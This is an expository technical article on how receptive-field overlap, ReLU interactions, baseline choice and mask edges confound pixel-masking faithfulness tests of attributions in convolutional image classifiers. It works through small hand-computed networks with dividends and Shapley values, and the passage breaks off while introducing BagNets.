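# Why masking pixels in convolutional networks confounds faithfulness tests

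## What a masking test does, and what a pixel reaches in a convolutional network

Researchers usually check an explanation of an image classifier by masking pixels. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" and an explanation marks the dog's left ear as important. The researcher covers the ear with a grey square and runs the network again. The "dog" score falls, and the researcher attributes the fall to the ear.

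That last step may be wrong, because many of the units that take in pixels of the ear also take in pixels of the cheek, or of the wall behind the dog, and the grey square changes what all of these units compute. The fall may come partly from losing the ear itself, partly from losing its combination with the cheek, and partly from the grey square, which is a new object in the picture.

### Attribution, and why researchers test it by masking

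An attribution gives each pixel or region of an image a score for how much it contributed to one output of the network. A faithfulness test checks whether those scores match what the network computes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would have pointed to. The two can conflict. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) observed in *RISE* that if a network recognises cars partly by the road under them, an attribution that highlights the road is right about the network but would score worse when compared with a hand-drawn box around the car.

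For real images, nobody has a correct explanation of the network's decision to compare with. An expert could write one only by already understanding how the network decides, and Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that such ground truth is generally impossible to collect. Masking avoids this problem because it needs only the network's output. If the network relied on a region, the output should change when the information in that region is removed.

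The simplest test masks one region and leaves everything else in place. With f(x) for the network's output on image x, the removal effect of a region is

removal effect = f(x) − f(x with the region masked).

In a deletion test, the tester masks regions one after another, from the highest attribution down, and tracks the output. In an insertion test, the tester starts from an empty image and restores regions in the same order. Petsiuk and colleagues, who gave both tests their usual form, plot the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels removed or restored and take the area under the curve. A good attribution should give a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. Testers usually continue until they have removed or restored every pixel, though *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that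 stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent.

A deletion test masks regions cumulatively, so only the first region is removed from an intact image. By the time the test masks the twentieth region, nineteen others are already masked. The drop at that step depends on the context, meaning which of the other regions are visible and which are masked. A region's drop on the deletion curve can therefore differ from its removal effect even when both are measured correctly.

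These tests replace pixels rather than remove them, because a network trained on whole images needs a value at every pixel. The replacement values are called the baseline. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, found that 26 explanation methods work by simulating the removal of features. Those for images use zeros, fixed default values, blur or the output of a generative model. Explanations and the tests of them therefore often use the same operation. An attribution computed by covering regions with grey squares presumably has an advantage in a deletion test that also uses grey squares.

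### From flipped digits to masked photographs

The deletion test began with handwritten digits, in Bach and colleagues' 2015 paper *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The paper introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output score back through the layers to the pixels, and tested it by "pixel flipping". The digits' pixels ranged from −1 (white) to 1 (black), with few values in between, so changing a pixel's sign turned white to black or black to white. Over 1,011 threes and 983 fours, flipping the pixels with the highest attribution first made the correct digit's score fall steeply, while starting with pixels scored near zero made it fall only slowly. Flipping high-scoring blank pixels turned a three into an eight. This agrees with the attribution, which had counted the gap on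 the left of the three as evidence for "three". But flipping those pixels added ink as well as removing the gap.

A colour photograph has no such natural opposite. Bach and colleagues noted that a grey box may mask a flower well but a grey road or a koala's fur badly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, nevertheless applied the procedure to photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9×9 pixels and replaced the squares with random values, most relevant first, until 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image, had been replaced. They chose random values because they considered a region relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They measured the average drop in score over all steps and over 5,040 images from each of three collections, repeating the test ten times to even out the randomness.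 LRP beat two older methods on all three collections.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a different baseline for each of their two tests. In the insertion test, when they restored regions onto a plain canvas, the outline of the restored part could itself mislead the network. An oval region, for example, might pass for a balloon. A blurred canvas lessened this problem and raised the insertion scores of all methods, so they adopted it. For deletion they used a constant colour instead, because a good classifier could fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives a reason to prefer deletion to insertion. A deletion test begins at the original image and stays near it for a while, whereas an insertion test begins at an arbitrary baseline, solid black in that paper, which is far from any photograph.

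Keeping the altered image close to the photograph doesn't guarantee a sound test either. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues filled each removed pixel by simple inpainting, which guesses the missing content from its surroundings. One method they tested, Integrated Gradients, adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the photograph. On a picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, the class score had mostly collapsed after 10 per cent of the pixels were replaced, yet the dog looked almost intact. They attributed this to an adversarial example, a set of small changes that disrupts the network's output but leaves the visible content alone. A steep deletion curve shows that the network is sensitive to the replaced pixels, but doesn't establish whether it had used them to recognise the dog.

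### Convolution and the receptive field

A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products to get the value of one unit. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) gives the example of a 5×5 kernel on a colour image, which needs 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights and one constant. The same kernel is used at every position, and the resulting units form a feature map. A layer has many kernels, each with its own map, and the next layer repeats the operation on these maps. The stride is the distance the kernel moves between positions; a stride of 2 roughly halves the width of the map.

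A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, usually follows a convolution and leaves positive values unchanged while setting negative ones to zero. Pooling layers shrink a map by combining the values in a small window, and max pooling keeps only the largest. The effects of two pixels add in a convolution, but a ReLU or max pooling can make their combined effect differ from the sum of their separate effects.

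The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can influence it. To find its width, one walks back from the unit towards the image. A unit with kernel size k takes in k neighbouring values from the layer below. The window of the unit next to it lies one stride s further on, so r neighbouring units take in k + (r − 1)s values between them. Araujo, Norris and Sim, in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), repeat this step down to the image and obtain, for a network with a single path from input to output,

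r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

The width of the receptive field is one plus a sum over the layers, where each layer contributes its kernel size minus one, times the product of the strides of all earlier layers. Three 3×3 layers with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7, a field of 7×7 pixels. With stride 2 in the first layer, the same kernels give 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11. A pooling layer contributes in the same way as a convolution. A ReLU adds nothing because it acts on single values and so has kernel size 1.

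### What a masked patch reaches

A masking test needs the reverse relation, the set of units that a given pixel can influence. Le and Borji call this set the projective field. At stride 1, a pixel reaches as many positions in every first-layer map as the kernel has cells, here 3×3. It reaches 5×5 positions in the second layer and 7×7 in the third. Pixels at the image's edges and corners reach somewhat fewer.

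Masking a patch of 16×16 pixels, well away from the border, can change any position in the third layer whose 7×7 field touches the patch. The field reaches three pixels in each direction from its center, so these positions form a square of 22×22 = 484. Only the inner 10×10 = 100 positions have fields that lie wholly inside the patch. The other 384 combine masked pixels with intact ones.

| Layer (3×3 kernels, stride 1) | Receptive field | Positions the patch can change | Field entirely masked | Field partly masked |
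|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 | 324 | 196 | 128 |
| 2 | 5×5 | 400 | 144 | 256 |
| 3 | 7×7 | 484 | 100 | 384 |

The share of mixed positions rises from 40 per cent in the first layer to 79 per cent in the third. A patch of width p reaches (p + r − 1)² positions when the field has width r, and (p − r + 1)² of these have only mask in their field. Once the field is wider than the patch, no position has only mask in its field. This is normally the case in deep networks. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) gives a field of 427 pixels at the last feature map of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, for input images only 224 pixels wide.

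Strides above 1 also make pixels differ in how many positions they reach. Le and Borji show that with a 5×5 kernel at stride 2, a pixel reaches 3×3, 3×2 or 2×2 positions, depending on where it lies. In trained networks of the ResNet family, Kim and colleagues found that these differences accumulate into a checkerboard pattern, in which some pixels influence the output much more than their immediate neighbours do, whatever the image. They traced the pattern to odd-sized kernels at stride 2. The results of masking single pixels therefore partly reflect this pattern.

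### How strongly the neighbours change

The count of 384 treats a unit that the mask clips by one column like a unit that it half covers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, supply the missing weights. They measure the influence of a pixel on a unit by the derivative, the change in the unit for a very small change in the pixel, and define the effective receptive field as the part of the field where this influence is more than negligible. (Le and Borji use the same term for the whole theoretical field.)

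Influence concentrates in the middle of the field because a central pixel has more routes to the unit. In the earlier example of three 3×3 layers, with all weights equal and no ReLU, the numbers of routes from successive positions along one dimension are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. With more layers, this profile approaches a Gaussian; for kernels of size 2, the counts are exactly the binomial coefficients. Luo and colleagues extend the result to random weights. In their experiments, a ReLU made the profile somewhat less Gaussian but kept its general shape.

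Route counts show how heavily the 16×16 patch masks each of the 384 mixed positions. Of these, 88 have less than 5 per cent of their routes in the mask, so the mask barely disturbs them. Another 40 have more than 95 per cent of their routes in the mask and are effectively fully masked. The remaining 256, over half of all the positions the patch reaches, are still mixed, with a substantial share of routes both inside and outside the mask.

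In the analysis by Luo and colleagues, the width of the effective field grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the theoretical field grows linearly. Training also widens the effective field. In a network that labels every part of a street scene and has a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels, the effective field grew during training from about 100 pixels across to almost 150. Kim and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the effective fields of pretrained ResNets and found instead that the width levels off with depth. ResNet-152 has a theoretical field of 1,451 pixels, against 427 for ResNet-50, but its fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 60 pixels, slightly below the 62 to 65 for ResNet-50.

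For masking, the absolute size matters more than this dispute. With a standard deviation of 65 pixels, a pixel 64 pixels from the centre of a unit's field still has about three fifths of the central pixel's influence. A mask affects the nearest units most, but in a 224-pixel photograph "near" covers at least half of the width. These profiles are also averages over many images and describe the effects of very small changes. A mask replaces the content entirely and can switch a ReLU on or off, so a unit may respond far more or less on a given photograph than its place on the curve suggests.

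### Overlap, interaction and mask artefact

A fall in the "dog" score after the ear disappears can therefore mislead in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

Receptive fields overlap, so the same units take in both the ear and the cheek. Overlap alone does not make the ear's removal effect depend on the cheek. In a network made only of convolutions and sums, the fields would overlap just as much, but the ear's removal effect would be the same whether the cheek was visible or masked.

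Interaction is the part of several regions' joint effect that does not come from adding the effects of smaller groups of those regions. It requires a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU or max pooling. Overlap in the early layers gives neighbouring regions many places to interact, but distant regions can also interact in a late layer or when the class scores (logits) are converted into probabilities. A deletion curve that plots probabilities includes the interaction from this conversion even when the regions' effects on the logits are additive.

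A mask artefact is the network's response to the baseline. The square adds its own colour and four sharp edges, and the masked photograph may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey report the objection that, in removal tests, the prediction may drop because the image has become abnormal, however important the missing region was. Researchers call a systematic shift of this kind missingness bias. It can arise even when the covered region held no evidence about the dog, such as when the grey square covers only bare wall.

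## A five-pixel network worked by hand

A network with five pixels has only 32 versions of its image, from intact to fully masked, so overlap, interaction and the effect of the mask are all open to exact calculation. Let the image be one row of pixels, x₁ to x₅, each equal to 1. The baseline is 0, so masking a pixel changes it from 1 to 0. Three units each add up three adjacent pixels, subtract 2 and apply a ReLU:

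u₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

u₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2)

u₃ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 2)

The network applies an ordinary convolution with kernel size 3 and stride 1, then adds the three resulting units to give the output f. In the intact image every unit equals 3 − 2 = 1, so f = 3.

Masking pixel 1 lowers u₁ to ReLU(2 − 2) = 0 and doesn't change the other two units, so the output falls by 1. Pixel 2 feeds two units, so masking it lowers the output by 2. Pixel 3 feeds all three, so masking it lowers the output by 3. The removal effects of the five pixels are therefore 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. They add up to 9, although the output is only 3 and never falls below 0. The sum exceeds the output because each unit's contribution of 1 is counted three times, once for each of its pixels.

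### The same removal effects without the ReLU

Now drop the ReLU and keep everything else. The output becomes

f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 2x₄ + x₅ − 6,

which is again 3 on the intact image. The removal effects are the weights of the pixels, so they are again 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The receptive fields overlap exactly as before. But this network is purely additive: pixel 3 contributes its 3 points whichever other pixels are visible. Here the sum of 9 is also right, because it is the distance from the intact image, at 3, to the empty one, at −6.

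In the network with the ReLU, no pixel contributes anything alone. If only pixel 3 is visible, each unit computes ReLU(1 − 2) = 0. Pairs don't contribute either, since two visible pixels give a unit at most ReLU(2 − 2) = 0. The output is above zero only when three adjacent pixels are visible.

The two networks give the same output for the intact image and for each of the five single-pixel removals, so a researcher with only those six outputs cannot tell them apart. Masking pixels 2 and 3 together separates them, because the additive network loses 5 points and the other loses 3. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) makes this objection to tests that cover one patch at a time, because removing a single element ignores how the elements depend on one another.

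The confound in the masking test therefore comes from the ReLU rather than the overlap. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) use the same fact in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* to detect from a network's weights which inputs can interact. A ReLU creates interactions only if masking pushes its input past the threshold. If the units subtracted 0 instead of 2, their sums would never be negative, whichever pixels were masked, and the network would be additive despite its ReLUs. If they subtracted 1, two visible pixels would be enough to activate a unit. The removal effects in both variants are still 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1.

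### Dividends

To tell such networks apart, one needs to know how much each set of pixels adds beyond what its smaller subsets already supply. Write f(123) for the output when only pixels 1, 2 and 3 are visible, and f(∅) for the output on the empty image, where every pixel holds the baseline. The dividend d(S) of a set S is

d(S) = f(S) − f(∅) − (the dividends of all smaller non-empty sets inside S).

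The name comes from John Harsanyi's 1963 work on dividing a coalition's winnings among its members. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to images, with regions as the members and the network's output as the winnings.

In the ReLU network, all single pixels and pairs have dividend 0. The set 123 has output 1 and no nonzero dividends to subtract, so d(123) = 1, and likewise d(234) = d(345) = 1. The set 1234 has output 2, and subtracting the dividends of 123 and 234 leaves 0. The full set has output 3, and subtracting the dividends of 123, 234 and 345 also leaves 0. Only these three of the 31 non-empty sets have a nonzero dividend. In the additive network, the single pixels have dividends 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and every larger set has dividend 0.

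There is a quicker way to get this result. When a network's output is a sum of units, its dividends are the sums of the units' dividends. A function that acts as a logical AND, giving a fixed amount only when every member of a set is present, has a single nonzero dividend, which belongs to that set. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) lists both properties among the axioms and theorems for the measure. Each unit in the ReLU network behaves as such an AND on this image.

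Ordinary convolutional units seldom drop to zero when only part of their receptive field is masked. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) required an architecture designed to make them do so, which gives each unit exactly one dividend, equal to its own activation. An ordinary unit can have several. If each pixel is 1 and masking sets it to 0, a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) has a dividend of 1 for each of its three pairs and −1 for the triple, because the pairs' dividends sum to 3 but the unit outputs only 2.

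Rearranging the definition gives the equation on which the rest of the algebra depends:

f(S) = f(∅) + (the dividends of all non-empty sets inside S).

Masking pixel i in the intact image eliminates every set that contains i and leaves the others untouched. Subtracting the two outputs gives the first identity:

**removal effect of i = sum of the dividends of all sets that contain i.**

The removal effect is d(123) + d(234) + d(345) = 3 for pixel 3 and d(123) = 1 for pixel 1. With five pixels, each pixel belongs to 16 sets, and its removal effect adds the d values of all 16 into one number.

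### Shapley values

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the pixels in its set and adds up each pixel's shares. In the ReLU network, every triple contributes 1/3 to each of its pixels, so the values are 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3. We get the same numbers by restoring the pixels to the empty image in every possible order and averaging how much the output rises when each pixel is restored. Restoring pixel 1 raises the output by 1 if pixels 2 and 3 are already there and by 0 otherwise. Pixel 1 comes last of the three in a third of all orders, so its average is 1/3.

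| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ReLU: removal effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| With ReLU: Shapley value | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| With ReLU: effect alone in an empty image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without ReLU: all three measures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the intact and empty images. Hamilton and colleagues recall the classical result that only Shapley values have this property and also treat interchangeable players alike, give nothing to players who change nothing, and give each player in a sum of games the sum of its values in the separate games. Partly for this reason, the Shapley value was the most common summary among the removal methods that Covert and colleagues compared. Calculating it exactly requires running the network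 on every subset of pixels, which takes 32 runs here and 2ⁿ for n regions.

An additive network with weights 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3 would have the same Shapley values as the ReLU network, so the values cannot be used to tell whether pixels interact. They also do poorly on a masking test if each value is taken as the drop in output from masking that pixel. The Shapley value of pixel 3 is 1, but masking it lowers the output by 3. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the removal effect counts each triple in full, while the Shapley value counts a third of it.

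### Removing pixels in sequence

In the intact image, removing pixel 1 lowers the output by 1. If pixel 2 has already been removed, removing pixel 1 doesn't change the output, because u₁ is already off. In a deletion test, the ranking being tested therefore also determines which effects the test measures.

If a ranking puts pixel 3 first, the output drops to 0 when that pixel is removed and stays there. The order of the other four pixels doesn't affect the curve, so all 24 rankings that begin with pixel 3 get the same perfect score. One of them is 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, which puts the two weakest pixels, 1 and 5, ahead of 2 and 4. Sarpong and Commey plot the curve of a random ranking as a reference. In this network, the average output under random removal is 1.2 after one step, 0.3 after two and 0 from then on, so even with a random ranking there is almost nothing left to measure after the second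 pixel.

An insertion test does distinguish these rankings. Restoring the pixels in the order 3, 2, 4, 1, 5 gives outputs of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, while the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 gives 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3. But the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 also gives 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best possible result, although it puts one of the weakest pixels first. In a deletion test, the same ranking gives 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the worst possible result. Both tests use a baseline of 0, but they disagree because a unit switches on only when all three of its pixels are present and switches off when any one is removed. In the additive network, the ranking 3, 2, 4, 1, 5 is best in both tests.

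A ranking by correctly measured removal effects can lose a deletion test, even though the test itself consists of removals. Four pixels are enough to show this. Suppose pixel a adds 0.4 by itself, while b, c and d together add 1 only when all three are visible. The removal effects are 0.4 for a and 1 for each of the others, so a ranks last. The Shapley values are 0.4 for a and 1/3 for each of the others, so a ranks first. In a deletion test, the output starts at 1.4 and a lower total is better. The Shapley order a, b, c, d gives outputs of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which total 1. The removal-effect order b, c, d, a gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, which total 1.2. The second order scores worse because it removes c and d before a, although removing them changes nothing once b is gone.

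The same example shows that there may be no single ranking that is best at every size. The best single pixel to show is a, but the best three are b, c and d. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) states that one ranking can be best at every size only if the best set of n features always lies inside the best set of n + 1. Additivity guarantees this, since the best n features are then those with the n largest contributions. When the condition fails, as it does here, the ranking with the largest area under the curve is a compromise between sizes, and its top few pixels need not be the best few.

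### Second differences and the choice of context

If removing one pixel mixes many dividends, an obvious remedy is to test pixels in pairs. The second difference of pixels i and j takes the output with both visible, subtracts the two outputs with only one visible, and adds the output with neither. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, explain it geometrically. The four cases are the corners of a rectangle, and the network's output is the height above each corner. When the two pixels' effects add, a plane passes through all four heights, and the second difference measures how far they depart from one. With a ReLU of the sum of two inputs, one height can lie off the plane through the other three.

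The other pixels must be in some state meanwhile, and this context decides what the second difference measures. Take the intact image first. A set that contains neither pixel adds its dividend to all four outputs, and with the signs +, −, −, + it cancels. A set that contains only i survives in two of the outputs, one with each sign, and cancels too. A set that contains both survives only in the first output. This gives the second identity:

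**second difference in the intact image = sum of the dividends of all sets that contain both i and j.**

In an empty image the four outputs are f(ij), f(i), f(j) and f(∅). The dividends of i and of j cancel as before, and no larger set is visible, so the third identity is

**second difference in an empty image = d(ij), the dividend of the pair alone.**

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proves all three identities in a more general form that also covers groups of any size and other ways of replacing the missing features.

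For pixels 2 and 3 of the ReLU network, the intact image gives

f(12345) − f(1345) − f(1245) + f(145) = 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2,

which is d(123) + d(234). In the empty image, f(23) − f(2) − f(3) + f(∅) = 0. Both numbers are correct. Pixels 2 and 3 interact strongly whenever pixel 1 or pixel 4 is there to complete a triple, and as a pair they do nothing. Intermediate contexts give intermediate answers: with only pixel 1 visible besides the pair the second difference is 1, with only pixel 5 visible it is 0.

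Pixels 1 and 5 share no unit. Their second difference is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0 in the intact image, and it is also 0 in every other context. But converting the output to a probability makes even these two pixels interact. If f is the logit for "dog" against one alternative, the outputs 3, 2, 2 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 0.953, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.731, and the second difference becomes −0.078.

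The sign of an interaction also depends on the starting image. Starting from the empty image, pixels 2 and 3 seem to cooperate, because neither has any effect without the other. Starting from the intact image, they seem redundant, because masking one lowers the output by 2 and masking the other lowers it by 3, but masking both lowers it by only 3, not 5. *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) starts its decomposition at the intact sample, so it would record a joint effect of −2 for this pair (3 = 2 + 3 − 2), although the same four outputs gave +2 above.

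A second difference in the intact image masks at most two regions, so every image stays close to a natural photograph, but it sums the dividends of every set that contains the pair. Isolating the pair requires taking the second difference in an empty image, where nearly everything is masked. For example, a photograph of 224×224 pixels, cut into patches of 16×16, has 196 patches. Isolating two of them means masking at least 194 in each of the four images, while leaving the rest in place means adding up the dividends of 2¹⁹⁴ sets.

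Averaging over contexts can reduce this problem. Tsang and colleagues regard the average squared second difference over all contexts as the thorough measure, but each added region doubles the number of contexts, so they average only the two extreme ones. For pixels 2 and 3, the squared differences in those two contexts are 4 and 0. Their average is 2, compared with 1.5 over all eight contexts. The shortcut is fairly close here, but it still gives the nearly empty image half the weight.

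Most dividends may be negligible. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that fewer than 100 sets with appreciable dividends are usually enough to reproduce a network's outputs on all masked versions of an input. If so, few terms matter in the sum for the intact image. But a single second difference doesn't identify these sets, and finding them requires outputs from images at every stage of masking, including the most heavily masked.

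### The same image with another baseline

The dividends so far assume a baseline of 0. If masking instead sets a pixel to 0.5, a mid-grey, a unit with all three pixels visible still equals 1. With two visible it equals 1 + 1 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, and with one or none it equals 0. Each pair therefore has a dividend of 0.5, and the triple has 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. Every unit now has three pairwise interactions and a negative three-way interaction, whereas with baseline 0 it had only a positive three-way interaction.

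With a baseline of 0.8, the interactions disappear. Even when all of a unit's inputs are masked, they sum to 2.4, which is above the unit's threshold, so the ReLU stays active and each visible pixel adds 0.2.

| Baseline | Output of the empty image | Removal effects | Dividends within one unit | Second difference of pixels 2 and 3, intact image | Same, empty image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | triple: 1 | 2 | 0 |
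| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | each pair: 0.5; triple: −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | each pixel: 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows use the same weights and image. With black masks, pixels 2 and 3 interact only in the intact image; with mid-grey masks, they interact only in the empty one; and with light grey masks, they don't interact in either. The change is easy to miss because the ranking of the pixels by removal effect stays the same in this symmetrical network. We therefore can't say whether two pixels interact without specifying what replaces a missing pixel.

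Ren and colleagues describe the change from black to mid-grey as a failure to remove the old information. In their example, a network recognises a bird's head from its forehead, eyes and beak together. If the mask only blurs the forehead, part of the score remains, and the calculation attributes it to the eyes and beak as if those two formed a separate pattern. They also give a case where the Shapley values are wrong. At x_p = 3 and x_q = 4, the function w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) has a single interaction of w when the baselines are 2 and 3, and each variable gets w/2. With both baselines at 1, the same function splits into a constant of 2w, single-variable dividends of −4w and −3w, and a pair dividend of 6w, so the Shapley values become −w and 0.

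Ren and colleagues propose choosing the baseline that leaves the simplest set of dividends. For the five-pixel network this is black, which leaves three non-zero dividends, compared with ten for 0.5 and five for 0.8. On real networks no fixed colour was reliably best. Ren and colleagues measured how much of the original interactions survived masking and how much was new, with lower scores better. On handwritten digits black scored 1.17, far worse than the average pixel value at 0.30, but on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 black scored 0.66 and the average 0.80. Baselines learned for the purpose scored 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on CIFAR-10, but they were optimised for simple dividends, so their advantage is partly built in.

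### A mask that makes an edge

A second small network shows what the edges of a mask do to the arithmetic. Take four equal pixels, all 1, and three units that respond to a rise in brightness from left to right:

f = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₃ − x₂) + ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Every pixel in the strip is 1, so f = 0. Masking the second pixel with 0 makes brightness rise between the second and third pixels, which raises the output from 0 to 1. The second pixel's removal effect is −1 because the mask created an edge, not because the pixel had been lowering the output. A baseline of 1 would have changed nothing, and a baseline of 2 would have created the edge between the first and second pixels instead.

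The identities hold here too. With baseline 0, pixels 2, 3 and 4 each have a dividend of 1, because a lone bright pixel on black has a rising edge on its left. Each neighbouring pair has a dividend of −1. The removal effect of pixel 2 is d(2) + d(12) + d(23) = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which matches the measured value. A uniform strip has no edges, but it has six non-zero dividends, which sum to zero in the intact image. The decomposition only assigns the outputs of masked images to sets of pixels, so it does not distinguish a pattern in the photograph from one created by the mask.

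This also casts doubt on an assumption that makes second differences easier to interpret. Tsang and colleagues assume that visible features do not specifically interact with baseline ones, which is plausible in their example of sentences with blanked-out words. But an edge unit responds specifically to a visible pixel beside a masked one.

Edge-sensitive units are common in trained convolutional networks. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) hypothesises that they cause the large activations along the border of a zeroed square in ResNet-50. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) argues that manipulating an image always introduces some extra evidence, and shows a barely visible mask that stops a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) proposes a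 "hallucination score" for such artefacts, which divides the number of edge pixels present only after masking by the number in the original. The score is undefined for the uniform strip, which has no edges, but on a photograph it roughly indicates how much outline the mask has added. It doesn't measure how strongly the network responds to that outline.

### Total and isolated effects

A good reply to much of the above is that the removal effect is a legitimate quantity as it stands. Masking pixel 3 does reduce the ReLU network's output from 3 to 0. Blücher and colleagues define relevance in this way, except that they replace the missing features with values sampled to fit the rest of the input. They state that the result includes every joint effect with the remaining features. Their relevances don't generally add up to the output, which they consider an advantage when the model isn't additive.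 The Shapley value of pixel 1 gives their view some support, because it is 1/3 even though masking pixel 1 changes the output by either 0 or 1, depending on the context.

Whether the total effect is a confound depends on the question. If we ask whether the network would still classify the image as a dog with the ear covered, we want the total effect, which includes the ear's interactions with the cheek. If a grey sticker covers the ear, the total effect also includes the network's response to the sticker's edges. If we ask whether the ear by itself is evidence for a dog, we want the isolated effect, and the interactions contaminate the measurement. For pixel 3, the total effect is 3 and the isolated effect is 0. The masking run measures the total effect correctly, but it is a mistake to read the 3 as the contribution of pixel 3 alone.

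Fumagalli and colleagues advise deciding beforehand whether to count a feature's interactions with other features fully, partly or not at all. The removal effect counts them fully, the Shapley value partly, and the effect of a feature alone against the baseline not at all. Anyone designing a faithfulness test has to make the same decision. A list of five zeros would correctly report the isolated effects in the ReLU network, but a test that removes single pixels would reject it. Attributions computed by masking one pixel at a time would pass that test perfectly, provided both use the same baseline, because the two calculations are identical.

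Computing two more outputs per pixel would show how much the total effect differs from the isolated effect. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) compares a feature's effect in context with its standalone effect and calls the difference its interaction. The standalone effect is the change in output when that feature alone is added to a background. For pixel 3, the in-context effect is 3 in both five-pixel networks, but the standalone effect is 0 with the ReLU and 3 without it, so the comparison distinguishes the networks. But Oh works with tables, where the background is another row of real data. For an image, "pixel 3 alone" again means an almost empty picture, or a patch pasted into a different photograph with edges of its own.

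Even a correct interaction value doesn't show whether an output needs both features or just one of them. Suppose an output is 1 if either feature is present, and both are. Against a background with neither, the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Now suppose the output needs both features, and only the first is present. Against a background with only the second, the output is 0 for the original input, 0 with the first feature replaced, 1 with the second replaced, and 0 with both replaced. The second difference is 0 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 again. The first feature has no effect on the original output in either example, because the second is already enough in the "either" case and is missing in the "both" case. In Oh's experiments, interaction values alone never distinguished the two cases, while labels that also used the features' separate effects identified them correctly about three quarters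 of the time.

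## How far apart regions interact: BagNets, ResNets and ConvNeXt

In the five-pixel network with the ReLU, pixels interacted only if they shared a unit. In a large photograph classifier, nearly every pair of regions shares some units, so nearly every pair could interact. If distant regions hardly interact in practice, a tester can estimate the effect of removing several well-separated regions together by adding up their individual effects, and this method will fail only for neighbouring regions. But if distant regions interact strongly, the effect of removing any region can depend on the rest of the picture.

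### A network whose distant regions cannot interact

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier in which distant regions cannot interact in the logits. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, which combine the feature maps at a single position and so don't widen the receptive field. This limits the last convolutional layer's receptive field to q×q pixels. They trained versions with q = 9, 17 and 33 and called them BagNets, after older "bag-of-features" classifiers that count local features and ignore where they are.

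For each q×q patch of the image, a BagNet computes 2,048 feature values, and a linear classifier turns them into one score per class. The logit of a class is the plain average of its patch scores:

logit = (score of patch 1 + score of patch 2 + … + score of patch P) / P.

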